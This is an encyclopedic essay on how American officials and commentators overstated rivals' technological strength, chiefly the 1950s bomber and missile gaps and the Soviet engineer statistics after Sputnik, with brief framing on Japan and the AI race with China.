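# Exaggerated fears of American technological decline, from the Soviet Union and Japan to the AI race with China

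## What it means to exaggerate a technological threat

Since the 1950s, American officials, scientists, journalists and executives have repeatedly warned that another country was about to overtake the United States in technology. In the late 1950s they feared Soviet bombers and missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, they also feared Soviet engineers and economic growth. Reports of advanced Soviet weapons caused alarm in the 1970s and 1980s, as did Japanese computers and memory chips in the 1980s. Since about 2017 the warnings have been about China and artificial intelligence (AI). Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan overtook the United States, and historians have since found many of those earlier warnings wrong or overstated. It is too early to judge the warnings about China.

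A *technological vulnerability claim* is a public or official warning that a rival has overtaken, or will soon overtake, the United States in a technology that matters for American power. Some of these claims are right, and some of the wrong ones are honest mistakes. Showing that the rival fell short is therefore not enough to show that someone exaggerated.

### Threat inflation and declinism

Scholars call the exaggeration of danger *threat inflation*. Thrall and Cramer, political scientists who edited the 2009 volume *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define it as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Their book mostly covers the Iraq war and the "War on Terror", but the definition applies reasonably well to technology.

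That definition is hard to apply for two reasons. "Effort" implies a purpose, which is hard to prove from documents decades later. Nor is anyone in a defence debate wholly disinterested, least of all an air force that wants more bombers and is responsible for counting the enemy's. Threat inflation can be defined more plainly as presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports, which avoids both problems. Under this definition, a senator who sincerely believes a wrong number and repeats it without the doubts that came with it still inflates the threat. So does an expert who gets the size of the danger right but predicts it too early or leaves out the word "may".

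*Declinism* is a broader and vaguer idea, the recurring belief that the United States is losing its leading position in the world. A declinist may point to public debt, a lost war or lazy consumers without mentioning technology. Declinism and threat inflation overlap when someone cites a rival's satellite or computer as proof of national decline.

### What a rival has and what it will have

For the Soviet cases, much of the record of what officials believed is in *National Intelligence Estimates* (NIEs). An NIE gives the US intelligence agencies' formal collective judgment, and agencies that disagree record their dissents in the text or footnotes. These dissents are useful to historians because they show that someone inside the government read the same evidence differently.

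A *current estimate* describes what a rival has now, while a *projection* describes what it will have by a later date. According to the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted four Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Good enough photographs could confirm or refute that current estimate, but in 1961 they could not do the same for a projection of the Soviet missile force in 1965.

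Analysts have to build projections out of assumptions. In *Same Old Songs* (2009), an essay in The American Interest, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg examined a 2003 projection by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that China's total output would pass America's around 2040. The projection assumed that China's growth would slow gradually and smoothly as the country got richer, with no serious crisis, and that American labour productivity would grow at a flat rate below its historical norm. If either assumption fails, the date changes. Even if both held, Friedberg noted, the average Chinese income would still be only about a third of the American one, so China could overtake America in total output and remain well behind in living standards and technical sophistication. A headline that gives the date without the assumptions makes the projection sound more certain than the bank's economists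 did.

### Judging a warning after the event

The same three questions apply to every case, from the bombers of 1955 to the AI models of 2026:

1. What exactly did the person claim, and for what date?
2. What did later evidence show?
3. What could the person have known at the time?

In *The Canard of Decline* (2013), published in The American Interest, the German editor Josef Joffe complains that prophecies of American decline either have no due date or have one that keeps receding. He cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted around the time of Sputnik that Soviet national income might overtake American national income by 1984 and would surely do so by 1997. The 1980 edition of Samuelson's textbook changed those years to 2010 and 2012. Joffe goes too far when he concludes that no fact can ever refute such predictions. Samuelson's forecast could fail because it specified a quantity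 and a year, and it did fail. The Soviet Union broke up before 1997, and all four of his dates have passed.

Later evidence, whether from archives, satellite photographs or production figures, can show that a claim was false, but not that it was an exaggeration, which depends on what people could have known at the time. In 1942 the physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one. They were mistaken. In June of that year Hitler decided against a crash programme, because the armaments minister Albert Speer and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. But the scientists in America had very little intelligence about the German programme, and the consequences of underestimating it would have been enormous. Their error was an honest one, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judges that they were right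 to push ahead on what they knew.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was the belief that the Soviet Union had a commanding lead in long-range missiles. The Army and the Navy disputed the alarming figures at the time, but other officials sidelined their dissents. Anyone who had seen those dissents and still spoke as though the matter were settled claimed more than the evidence supported.

Whether a warning was an exaggeration depends a good deal on what the speaker had reason to believe. The government kept the true state of the Soviet force secret for years, so a newspaper columnist and an intelligence chief could deserve different judgments for making the same false claim. A warning that happened to come true may still have been an exaggeration if the person who gave it had no good grounds for it.

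### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Even an accurate count can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made this argument to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in September 2023. His testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, distinguishes *innovation capacity*, a country's ability to produce new technologies first, from *diffusion capacity*, its ability to spread new technologies through its whole economy. The two usually go together, since the country that invents a technique has a head start in using it. When they differ, Ding argues, diffusion capacity is the better guide to long-run economic growth.

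The electrification of factories shows why. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding told Cardiff Garcia (2024) that factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained little, and the large gains came only when they rearranged the factory floor so that each machine had its own electric drive. The invention was available to everyone long before most firms learned how to use it, and they needed many ordinary engineers to learn.

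Warnings about a rival's technology tend to rely on *input measures*, which count what goes into technology, such as engineers, papers, patents or spending. These figures are easy to collect and compare across countries, and they mostly track innovation capacity. The Soviet Union did very well on doctorates and research spending but never managed to computerise its economy at scale. Ding also cites a study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, which found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated tracked later changes in productivity more closely than research spending and patenting rates did.

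Ding applied the distinction to China by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a country ranking from the World Intellectual Property Organization. On the innovation indicators, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, China's average rank was 13.8, close to the American average of 11.9. On the diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities, China's average rank was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Counts of graduates have a similar weakness. Some analysts had cited China's huge number of computer science graduates as a strength in AI. Ding set a low bar for quality, requiring only that a university employ at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21, 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones met it.

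That second comparison also measures an input, though a better chosen one, and both sets of figures predate the spread of chatbots. Ding also told the senators that the argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains or military power. The threat from a missile force depends first on how many missiles the rival has and whether they work.

People also disagree about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. The American AI company Anthropic has argued that a regime could deploy a new model's military capabilities "in weeks, not years". Ding answers in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which find uses in nearly every industry, have never spread through economies or armed forces that quickly. In the conversation with Garcia, though, Ding called it reasonable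 to suggest that AI might differ, because AI systems may help to build better ones. If they do, being first could matter more than the history of the factory suggests.

Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. Ding told the committee that China trailed its competitors by "years, not months" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Ding had first published that judgment that year, with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. It too can be checked against later evidence, because it gives a rough size for the gap.

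### Who describes the pattern as recurrent

The best-known account of American declinism is *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (Huntington, 1988), an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He wrote that the country had reached the peak of its fifth wave of declinism since the 1950s. The first wave came with Sputnik. The second, in the late 1960s, grew out of the Vietnam War and the rise of Europe and East Asia, and the third out of the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. The fourth followed at the end of the 1970s, with the Iranian revolution, the Soviet arms build-up and the invasion of Afghanistan. Budget and trade deficits, the stock market crash of October 1987 and fear of Japan produced the fifth. Only the waves over Sputnik and Japan, and to some extent the one over Soviet arms, had much to do with a rival's technology, though people sometimes cite all five as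 false alarms about technology.

Huntington thought the alarms had some use. Joffe quotes his line that "Declinism is a theory that has to be believed to be invalidated," meaning that Americans become frightened, change course and so avoid the decline they feared. Joffe connects this with what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people act on it. Anyone whose warning did not come true can use this idea to argue that it failed because the country listened.

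The defence that a warning prompted the effort that proved it wrong fails for estimates of a rival's current strength. No American school reform or weapons programme could change how many missiles the Soviet Union already had in 1961. The defence may hold for a projection that a rival will pull ahead, depending on which side departed from the forecast. If the United States advanced faster than forecast, the warning may have helped. If the rival never built what the forecasters expected, an American effort to catch up is unlikely to be the reason.

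Later writers agree that the alarms recur but not on how many there have been. Like Huntington, Joffe counts five waves, but Joffe's fifth was under way around 2012, long after Huntington's list ended. In the doctoral thesis *National security panics*, Cramer (2002), who co-edited the 2009 volume, counts three American panics over exaggerated threats, peaking in 1950, 1960 and 1980. *Alarums and Excursions*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours a more modest foreign policy, argues that American leaders "serially exaggerate" the country's vulnerability.

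Ding is the most direct about technology. In an interview with Ke (2024), *Unveiling Misconceptions and Strategic Insights in the US-China AI Competition*, Ding said the United States tends "to consistently overestimate its technological rivals", and named the Soviet Union, Japan and now China. Ding told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that neglect of diffusion was one reason for this tendency. *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay from just after the 2024 presidential election, also calls overestimating rivals a "habit" of the past century.

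"Consistently" is a strong word for this evidence. Of Ding's three examples, two have ended and the third is the case in dispute. Huntington, Joffe and Ding all argue from famous warnings that failed, but measuring how often such warnings are wrong would require a full list, including those that came true. *Americans Still Underestimate China* (2025), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposite complaint, that many policymakers still see China as weak.

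Several of the writers who describe the pattern of mistaken predictions do not treat it as proof that current warnings are wrong. Friedberg warned in 2009 that the failure of earlier predictions did not refute the current ones, since the strengths that had let the country recover before might be gone. Huntington expected renewal because American politics was open and the American economy competitive, but Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) questions whether either still holds. Joffe thinks American decline unlikely but grants that prophets of decline are sometimes right, as in Britain's case. Rudyard Kipling published a poem in 1897, at the height of the British Empire, that imagined its navies melting away, and Joffe reckons he was early by only a generation.

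## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

### Counting bombers over Moscow

At the Soviet Aviation Day display over Moscow on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew, and raised its projections sharply. American intelligence agencies predicted in the National Intelligence Estimate of 1956 that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons. The expected Soviet lead became known as the "bomber gap".

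The display was only part of the evidence. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of documents and histories, describes the rest. The Bisons came from a single plant at Fili, in Moscow. Analysts worked out its floor space from German reconnaissance photographs taken during the Second World War. They then assumed that the plant ran two shifts, that output would rise along a "learning curve" as the workforce gained experience, and that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. They also believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to hit a long list of American targets, which by American calculations would take about 500 bombers. The production estimate came to the same number, so the two estimates seemed to confirm each other.

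A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor used the bombers' tail numbers to find a flaw in the Air Force's production estimate. The Air Force had assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. Attachés had photographed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never one ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Proctor's group concluded that the plant built the bombers in batches of five, which cut the projected output roughly in half. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

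In Kaplan's account, the tail numbers on Soviet bombers did more to end the bomber gap than the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and often gets the credit. Even so, Kaplan writes, the two sides of the debate were still deadlocked when Sputnik went up in October 1957. The agencies then dropped the high bomber figures, reasoning that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead. This let everyone keep believing that Moscow wanted a large nuclear force aimed at the United States.

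The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) estimated that Soviet factories had produced about 115 Bisons and 60 Bears, a turboprop bomber, by mid-1959. About 120 of these aircraft were in operational units. The United States built 744 B-52 bombers before production ended in 1962. Nobody has fully explained the 28 Bisons seen in 1955. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviets flew the same aircraft around in a long loop. Kaplan treats that as an unconfirmed theory. The Soviets may have flown every Bison they had.

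### From test launches to a projected force

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket. On 12 November the American agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with an all-out crash programme. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure. By his account, Air Force Intelligence had replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500. In December the agencies brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States then planned to have 65 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, by 1961. The feared gap was the difference between the projected Soviet force and this planned American one.

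By 1960 the analysts had a more elaborate method. The February 1960 estimate and the internal CIA history that Bird and Bird print, by the analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, show how it worked:

1. **Tests.** American radar in Turkey and other sensors tracked Soviet test launches. A panel of outside experts that advised the CIA had expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort.
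2. **Starting date.** From the test record the agencies judged that the first operational missiles, "a few—say, 10", should count as ready on 1 January 1960. They chose the date for planning purposes and had not seen the missiles.
3. **Soviet requirements.** The analysts calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would want in order to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, together with unprotected missile sites and command posts. They did not know how accurate or reliable the missile was, so they ran the sum twice. With the best plausible missile the answer for mid-1961 was 225 on launchers, and with the worst it was 470. If the planner also wanted to destroy protected missile sites, the answers rose to 480 and 1,340.
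4. **Production.** Floor space and a learning curve again gave an assumed factory output. The low end of the projection matched the output of one plant and the high end that of two.
5. **Launchers.** The analysts assumed that about a quarter of the missiles would be out of service at any time, so the Soviets would build launchers for about 75 percent of them. A stock of 175 to 270 missiles in mid-1961 became 140 to 200 on launchers.

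No step in this chain required anyone to have found a deployed missile. The third step was especially weak, since its results ran from 225 to 1,340 depending on what the analyst assumed. Six months later, the agencies conceded that such sums were "too various to provide a reliable basis for estimating Soviet ICBM force goals" in their August 1960 estimate, available in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

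The missile the Soviets were testing, which the Americans called the SS-6, flew well, and analysts assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. Hardly anyone questioned this assumption, and it proved the most damaging. The missile was huge, it burned supercooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller successor. The Soviets kept testing the SS-6, which looked like preparation for a large force but was also consistent with a very small one.

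### What each agency projected

In February 1960 the agencies agreed on a range of 140 to 200 launchers but disagreed about where in that range the true number fell. In an advance copy of the conclusions, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the Army and the Navy put it at about 140. By August they had abandoned the range. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), from the following May, lists the forecasts for mid-1961 made in 1960 as 150 by the CIA, 200 by the Air Force and 50 by the Army and Navy. Kaplan dates the figure of 50 to February, but in the declassified texts the two services adopted it only in August.

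The later figures in the table are estimates from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) and the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961). Parkinson and Potter supply the actual number, which analysts established later in the 1960s. The American figure is Daniel Ellsberg's.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
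| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "no more than a few" |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 |
| **Actual Soviet launchers** | **4** |
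| **American ICBMs at the same date** | **about 40** |

The Air Force gave the highest estimate in almost every round, and it also disagreed with the others about Soviet aims. Major General James Walsh, its intelligence chief, argued that the Soviet Union wanted more than the ability to deter an American attack. He thought it sought "decisive military superiority", enough to dictate terms or to destroy the United States as a world power. By that reasoning, a small force made no sense, and the absence of visible missiles meant only that nobody had found them yet. In June 1961 the Air Force was still projecting 1,450 Soviet launchers for 1966. Intelligence officers at SAC went further, claiming in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

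The Army's intelligence chief made the opposite argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that to dismiss it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although even the figure of 50 was more than ten times the real number. But the Army and Navy also had something to gain, since a small Soviet missile force would weaken the Air Force's claim on the defence budget, and others discounted their figures for that reason. Navy intelligence also had a poor reputation because its head had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

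### The public alarm

Few people outside the government knew about any of these disagreements. What they heard came mostly from leaks, speeches and Soviet propaganda.

The first big leak was of the Gaither report, a secret study that a committee of outside experts finished in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. Its contents soon reached the newspapers. Eisenhower had asked the committee for a second opinion on early warning of a Soviet attack and on protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Kaplan said at the JFK Library that the committee mainly feared a coming year of maximum danger, when Soviet missiles might destroy so much of SAC on the ground that the United States could not hit back in strength.

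This fear did not strictly depend on the Soviets having more missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research contractor, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a first strike. The argument was a good one, and the Air Force dispersed its bombers more widely. But the argument still depended on the Soviets having a force large enough to carry out the strike, and RAND's analysts took the size of that force from the official estimates. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving contractors its estimates, so hardly anyone at RAND knew that the Army and Navy were predicting 50.

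The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. CIA analysts accepted the mass production as fact in a paper that June. When his son once asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles was not so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. Naftali, who has worked with the Soviet records, thinks Khrushchev was bluffing from weakness and feared that the Americans would exploit that weakness if they knew about it. Khrushchev may also have known how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados told the JFK Library audience that William Whalen, an American colonel spying for Moscow, had access to the National Intelligence Estimates.

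Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been Secretary of the Air Force and hoped to run for president, led on the issue in Congress. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. Lanphier said that CIA staff were concealing Soviet missile tests from Dulles. An Air Force colonel looked into it and confirmed the CIA's count of six ICBM tests. Lanphier objected that Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile ready, so six could not lead to the 100 Soviet missiles projected for 1959 or 1960. His reasoning was sound, but he concluded that the Soviets must have run more tests, when in fact the projection was too high. Dulles and his staff slowly came to accept this over the following months.

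Symington took his complaint to Eisenhower on 29 August. The president had already asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and had learned how many false assumptions went into it, so he was not inclined to believe in a new gap. But he could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights, so he seemed complacent to Symington and his allies.

The government added to the suspicion by changing the basis of its estimates. Until 1960 officials had mostly told Congress what the Soviets *could* build. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets probably *would* build, and that there was no gap. The new basis was better, but to a Democrat in an election year it looked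 as though the administration had removed the gap by redefining it. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing to find out "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and again in the 1960 presidential race. He was sometimes careful, once saying that he wanted to avoid conflicting claims about dates and numbers, and that in an uncertain age "I want us to err on the side of security". At other times he treated the outcome as settled. In October 1960 he told television viewers that because of the Soviet breakthrough in space and missiles "they are going to be ahead of us" in the early 1960s.

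By then Kennedy had received an intelligence briefing from Dulles. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, describes Dulles's letter to Eisenhower about it. Dulles had visited Kennedy on 23 July 1960 and talked for a little over two hours about world affairs, including Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department.

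Day fairly concludes that Kennedy was not ignorant of the intelligence after July, but Kennedy probably did not learn from the briefing that the gap was false. Day writes that CIA analysts believed in no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs. That may match what they thought the Soviets had at the time, but it does not match their projections. The estimate in force on 23 July was the one from February, which projected 140 to 200 launchers by the middle of the next year, and the CIA's own figure a week later was 150. An honest summary of those documents would have led Kennedy to expect a dangerous year. It should also have included the fact that the agencies had not found a single operational launch site outside the test range, but Dulles's letter does not show whether he mentioned that.

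### How the gap closed

U-2 photographs could not settle the question because they covered only part of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960, Francis Gary Powers set out in a U-2 to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, in northern Russia. The Soviets shot down the plane and captured him, and U-2 flights over the country ended.

Their replacement was Corona, a secret satellite that took photographs and dropped the film back to earth in a capsule. After a long run of failures it succeeded in August 1960, and that one mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The images were much coarser than the U-2's, but the analysts were now trying to show that no large missile force was hidden anywhere, and for that they needed wide coverage more than fine detail.

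A second source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who first met British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. The CIA did not take his word as proof. In the June estimate, the majority still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100, but admitted that they could not confirm the location of any outside the test range.

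In photographs from that June and July, analysts found ICBM complexes under construction, and by September they had positively identified three. The launch pads resembled those in a new area of the test range, which the Soviets had built for a smaller missile still in trials. The complex closest to completion would not be finished until early 1962. Many of the other suspected sites contained nothing. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the likely deployment areas, and on 21 September they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. With real construction sites to count, they also projected 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number that year was 91.

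Officials took longer to correct the public record. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. Newspapers carried the story within a day, and Kennedy told a press conference that it was too early to judge. McNamara was right, but he was ahead of the official estimates. That same month Sherman Kent, who oversaw the National Intelligence Estimates, was drafting a note for Dulles to use in Congress. Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that "we would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. But he felt that the missile was too important for the agencies to do that. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the missile gap, published the substance of the new estimate. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric,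 said plainly in a speech that the United States was ahead.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes, and Kennedy later expanded the missile force further. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The false numbers cannot fully explain this build-up, because much of it came after September 1961, when the president and his advisers knew the numbers were wrong. The services wanted the weapons, the Soviet force really was going to grow, and Kennedy had campaigned on a promise of stronger defence. But the scare had made a large missile programme look like a way to catch up when the United States was already ahead.

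Kennedy came to see the missile gap as an embarrassment. In an Oval Office conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it.

### Whether the estimates were exaggerated

The CIA's fullest defence of the estimates is a paper that Howard Stoertz, who had worked on them, wrote for the agency's director in November 1968. He argued that they "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". The agencies kept the estimates secret and did not compare Soviet forces with American ones. Politicians and journalists made that comparison, at a time when Soviet successes in space had caused widespread fear.

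This argument is persuasive about the mood of the time, since Sputnik would have caused alarm whatever the CIA wrote. It is less persuasive about the missile gap itself, which was a claim based on numbers that originated with the intelligence agencies. Stoertz acknowledged this when he wrote that both defenders and critics of the administration used the estimates in public, and he conceded that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force.

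The CIA's later summary, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The British record counts against calling them reasonable. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately from very similar, possibly identical, raw intelligence. The estimates differed largely because British and American analysts made different assumptions about Soviet behaviour.

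The British were more accurate than the Americans on ICBMs, but for most of the period they did relatively badly on Soviet medium-range missiles, the kind that could reach Britain. In June 1961 the Americans had estimated 250 to 300 launchers for the medium-range missiles, and new evidence that summer strongly supported that estimate. British success with ICBMs may have come partly from assumptions that happened to suit those missiles.

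The evidence in the American estimators' own files is more damaging to them. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, worked out from American experience that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. There was no sign of them. The estimators decided that a lack of evidence could not count as evidence of absence, which was reasonable when so much of the country was unphotographed. But that uncertainty called for a very wide range, starting at a handful of missiles, and the range they gave in February 1960 started at 140. They inflated the threat chiefly by being too sure of it, even though they warned that figures for later years would need review.

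The Air Force's error is harder to excuse, because its intelligence chief still insisted in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, even though he had the satellite photographs. One of his four reasons, that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", took Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles as proof that he had them.

Symington and Kennedy did not invent their figures, and neither could have known that the true number was four. But Dulles had told Symington in person that the evidence for his informant's story did not exist, and Symington kept making the charge. Kennedy's conduct is harder to judge. Dismissing Khrushchev's claims as a bluff in 1960 would have been a real risk for a president or a candidate, with Berlin under threat and no photographs to point to. Still, Kennedy said on television that October that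 the Soviets would pull ahead, when he could have defended saying only that they might.

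## Soviet engineers, economic growth and cybernetics after Sputnik

After October 1957, a broader fear took hold that the Soviet system was better than the American one at training scientists, increasing production and running an economy. Satellite photographs eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they could not show whether this fear was justified. People who believed the Soviet system was better cited student numbers, growth rates and the plans of Soviet computer enthusiasts.

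### What Sputnik proved

The Soviet Union did beat the United States into orbit with Sputnik. The satellite weighed 184 pounds, so only a powerful rocket could have launched it. The one the United States was preparing weighed 21.5 pounds. The American press treated Sputnik as a national disaster. According to American Heritage, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* gave it the kind of banner headline they reserved for events like Pearl Harbor and D-Day, and *Newsweek* threw away 1.3 million copies of a cover about Detroit's new cars.

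The United States did lag behind the Soviet Union in rockets, but only briefly. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) describes the US Army's launch of a Jupiter C rocket from Cape Canaveral on 20 September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik. The rocket carried a dummy fourth stage filled with sand. With a working fourth stage, it could probably have put a small satellite into orbit, but the government had assigned the satellite launch to a separate project, Vanguard, whose first two attempts failed. A rocket of the Jupiter C family launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

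Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not worry him at all, and the political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion about the satellite, found no sign of panic. The alarm was strongest among journalists, politicians and experts, some of whom judged Soviet society as a whole by the launch. Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard who studied Soviet education, told a conference in November 1957 that Sputnik had shown the superiority of Soviet scientific training. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Sputnik Called Proof Of Russian Advances* (1957), he said that the 1.5 million pupils who finished Soviet high school that year had spent five times as many hours on science as a college like MIT required for entry.

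One launch could not show that Soviet schools and science were better than America's. Getting to space first also depends on how much money a government puts into the rocket and which engineers it assigns, so a country with mediocre schools can beat one with excellent schools. By 1959 many American scientists had visited Soviet laboratories, and *Time*'s "Scouting the Russians" collected their opinions. They thought Soviet science was at its best in physics, very good in some other areas, and "never overwhelming".

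### "Two to three times" as many engineers

DeWitt's opinion carried weight because he had compiled the figures himself. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian of science David Kaiser (2012) traces what happened to those figures. Three large studies of Soviet scientific training appeared between 1955 and 1961. DeWitt wrote two of them at Harvard's Russian Research Center, and Alexander Korol, another émigré, wrote the third at MIT's Center for International Studies. The CIA secretly funded both centres, but the studies were public.

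Korol and DeWitt both warned readers not to compare Soviet and American totals directly. Soviet degrees did not correspond to American ones, and a student might specialise in one of eleven branches of non-ferrous metallurgy. Many Soviet engineers went into administration and never did any research. Both men suspected that institutes lowered their standards when they were about to miss a quota. The biggest problem was the correspondence students, who held full-time jobs, posted their homework to an instructor and never entered a laboratory. Some instructors had 80 students each. By 1960 part-time students of this sort made up more than half of Soviet enrolment. Korol refused to print Soviet and American figures side by side, while DeWitt printed them with long warnings and an appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of Soviet statistics.

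His tables seemed to show that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many people a year in science and engineering as the United States. Kaiser (2020), in a lecture at MIT, explained how the ratio was calculated. The United States had three times as many full-time students in higher education as the Soviet Union, but counting evening and correspondence students cut its lead to four to three. Nearly three-quarters of Soviet students were in technical fields, compared with a quarter of American ones. So for every 400 American students, 100 were in technical fields, compared with nearly 225 of the corresponding 300 Soviet students, a Soviet lead of more than two to one.

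The result depends heavily on the correspondence students. Without them, the comparison is a quarter of three against three-quarters of one, which is a tie. (This assumes that part-time students chose technical subjects as often as full-time students did.)

The categories were misleading too. The ratio that newspapers reported for engineers and applied scientists covered graduates in engineering, agriculture and health, and left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. It counted nurses, dentists and many farm specialists, some of them trained in the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. When Kaiser replaced agriculture and health with science and mathematics, the Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten. In physics, which the alarmed commentators usually considered the most important field, DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

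Very little of this reached the public. In November 1954, after DeWitt published a preview of his first study, the *New York Times* ran the front-page headline "Russia Is Overtaking U.S. in Training of Technicians". Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were already repeating the "two to three times" figure in speeches and testimony to Congress before Sputnik, without the warnings.

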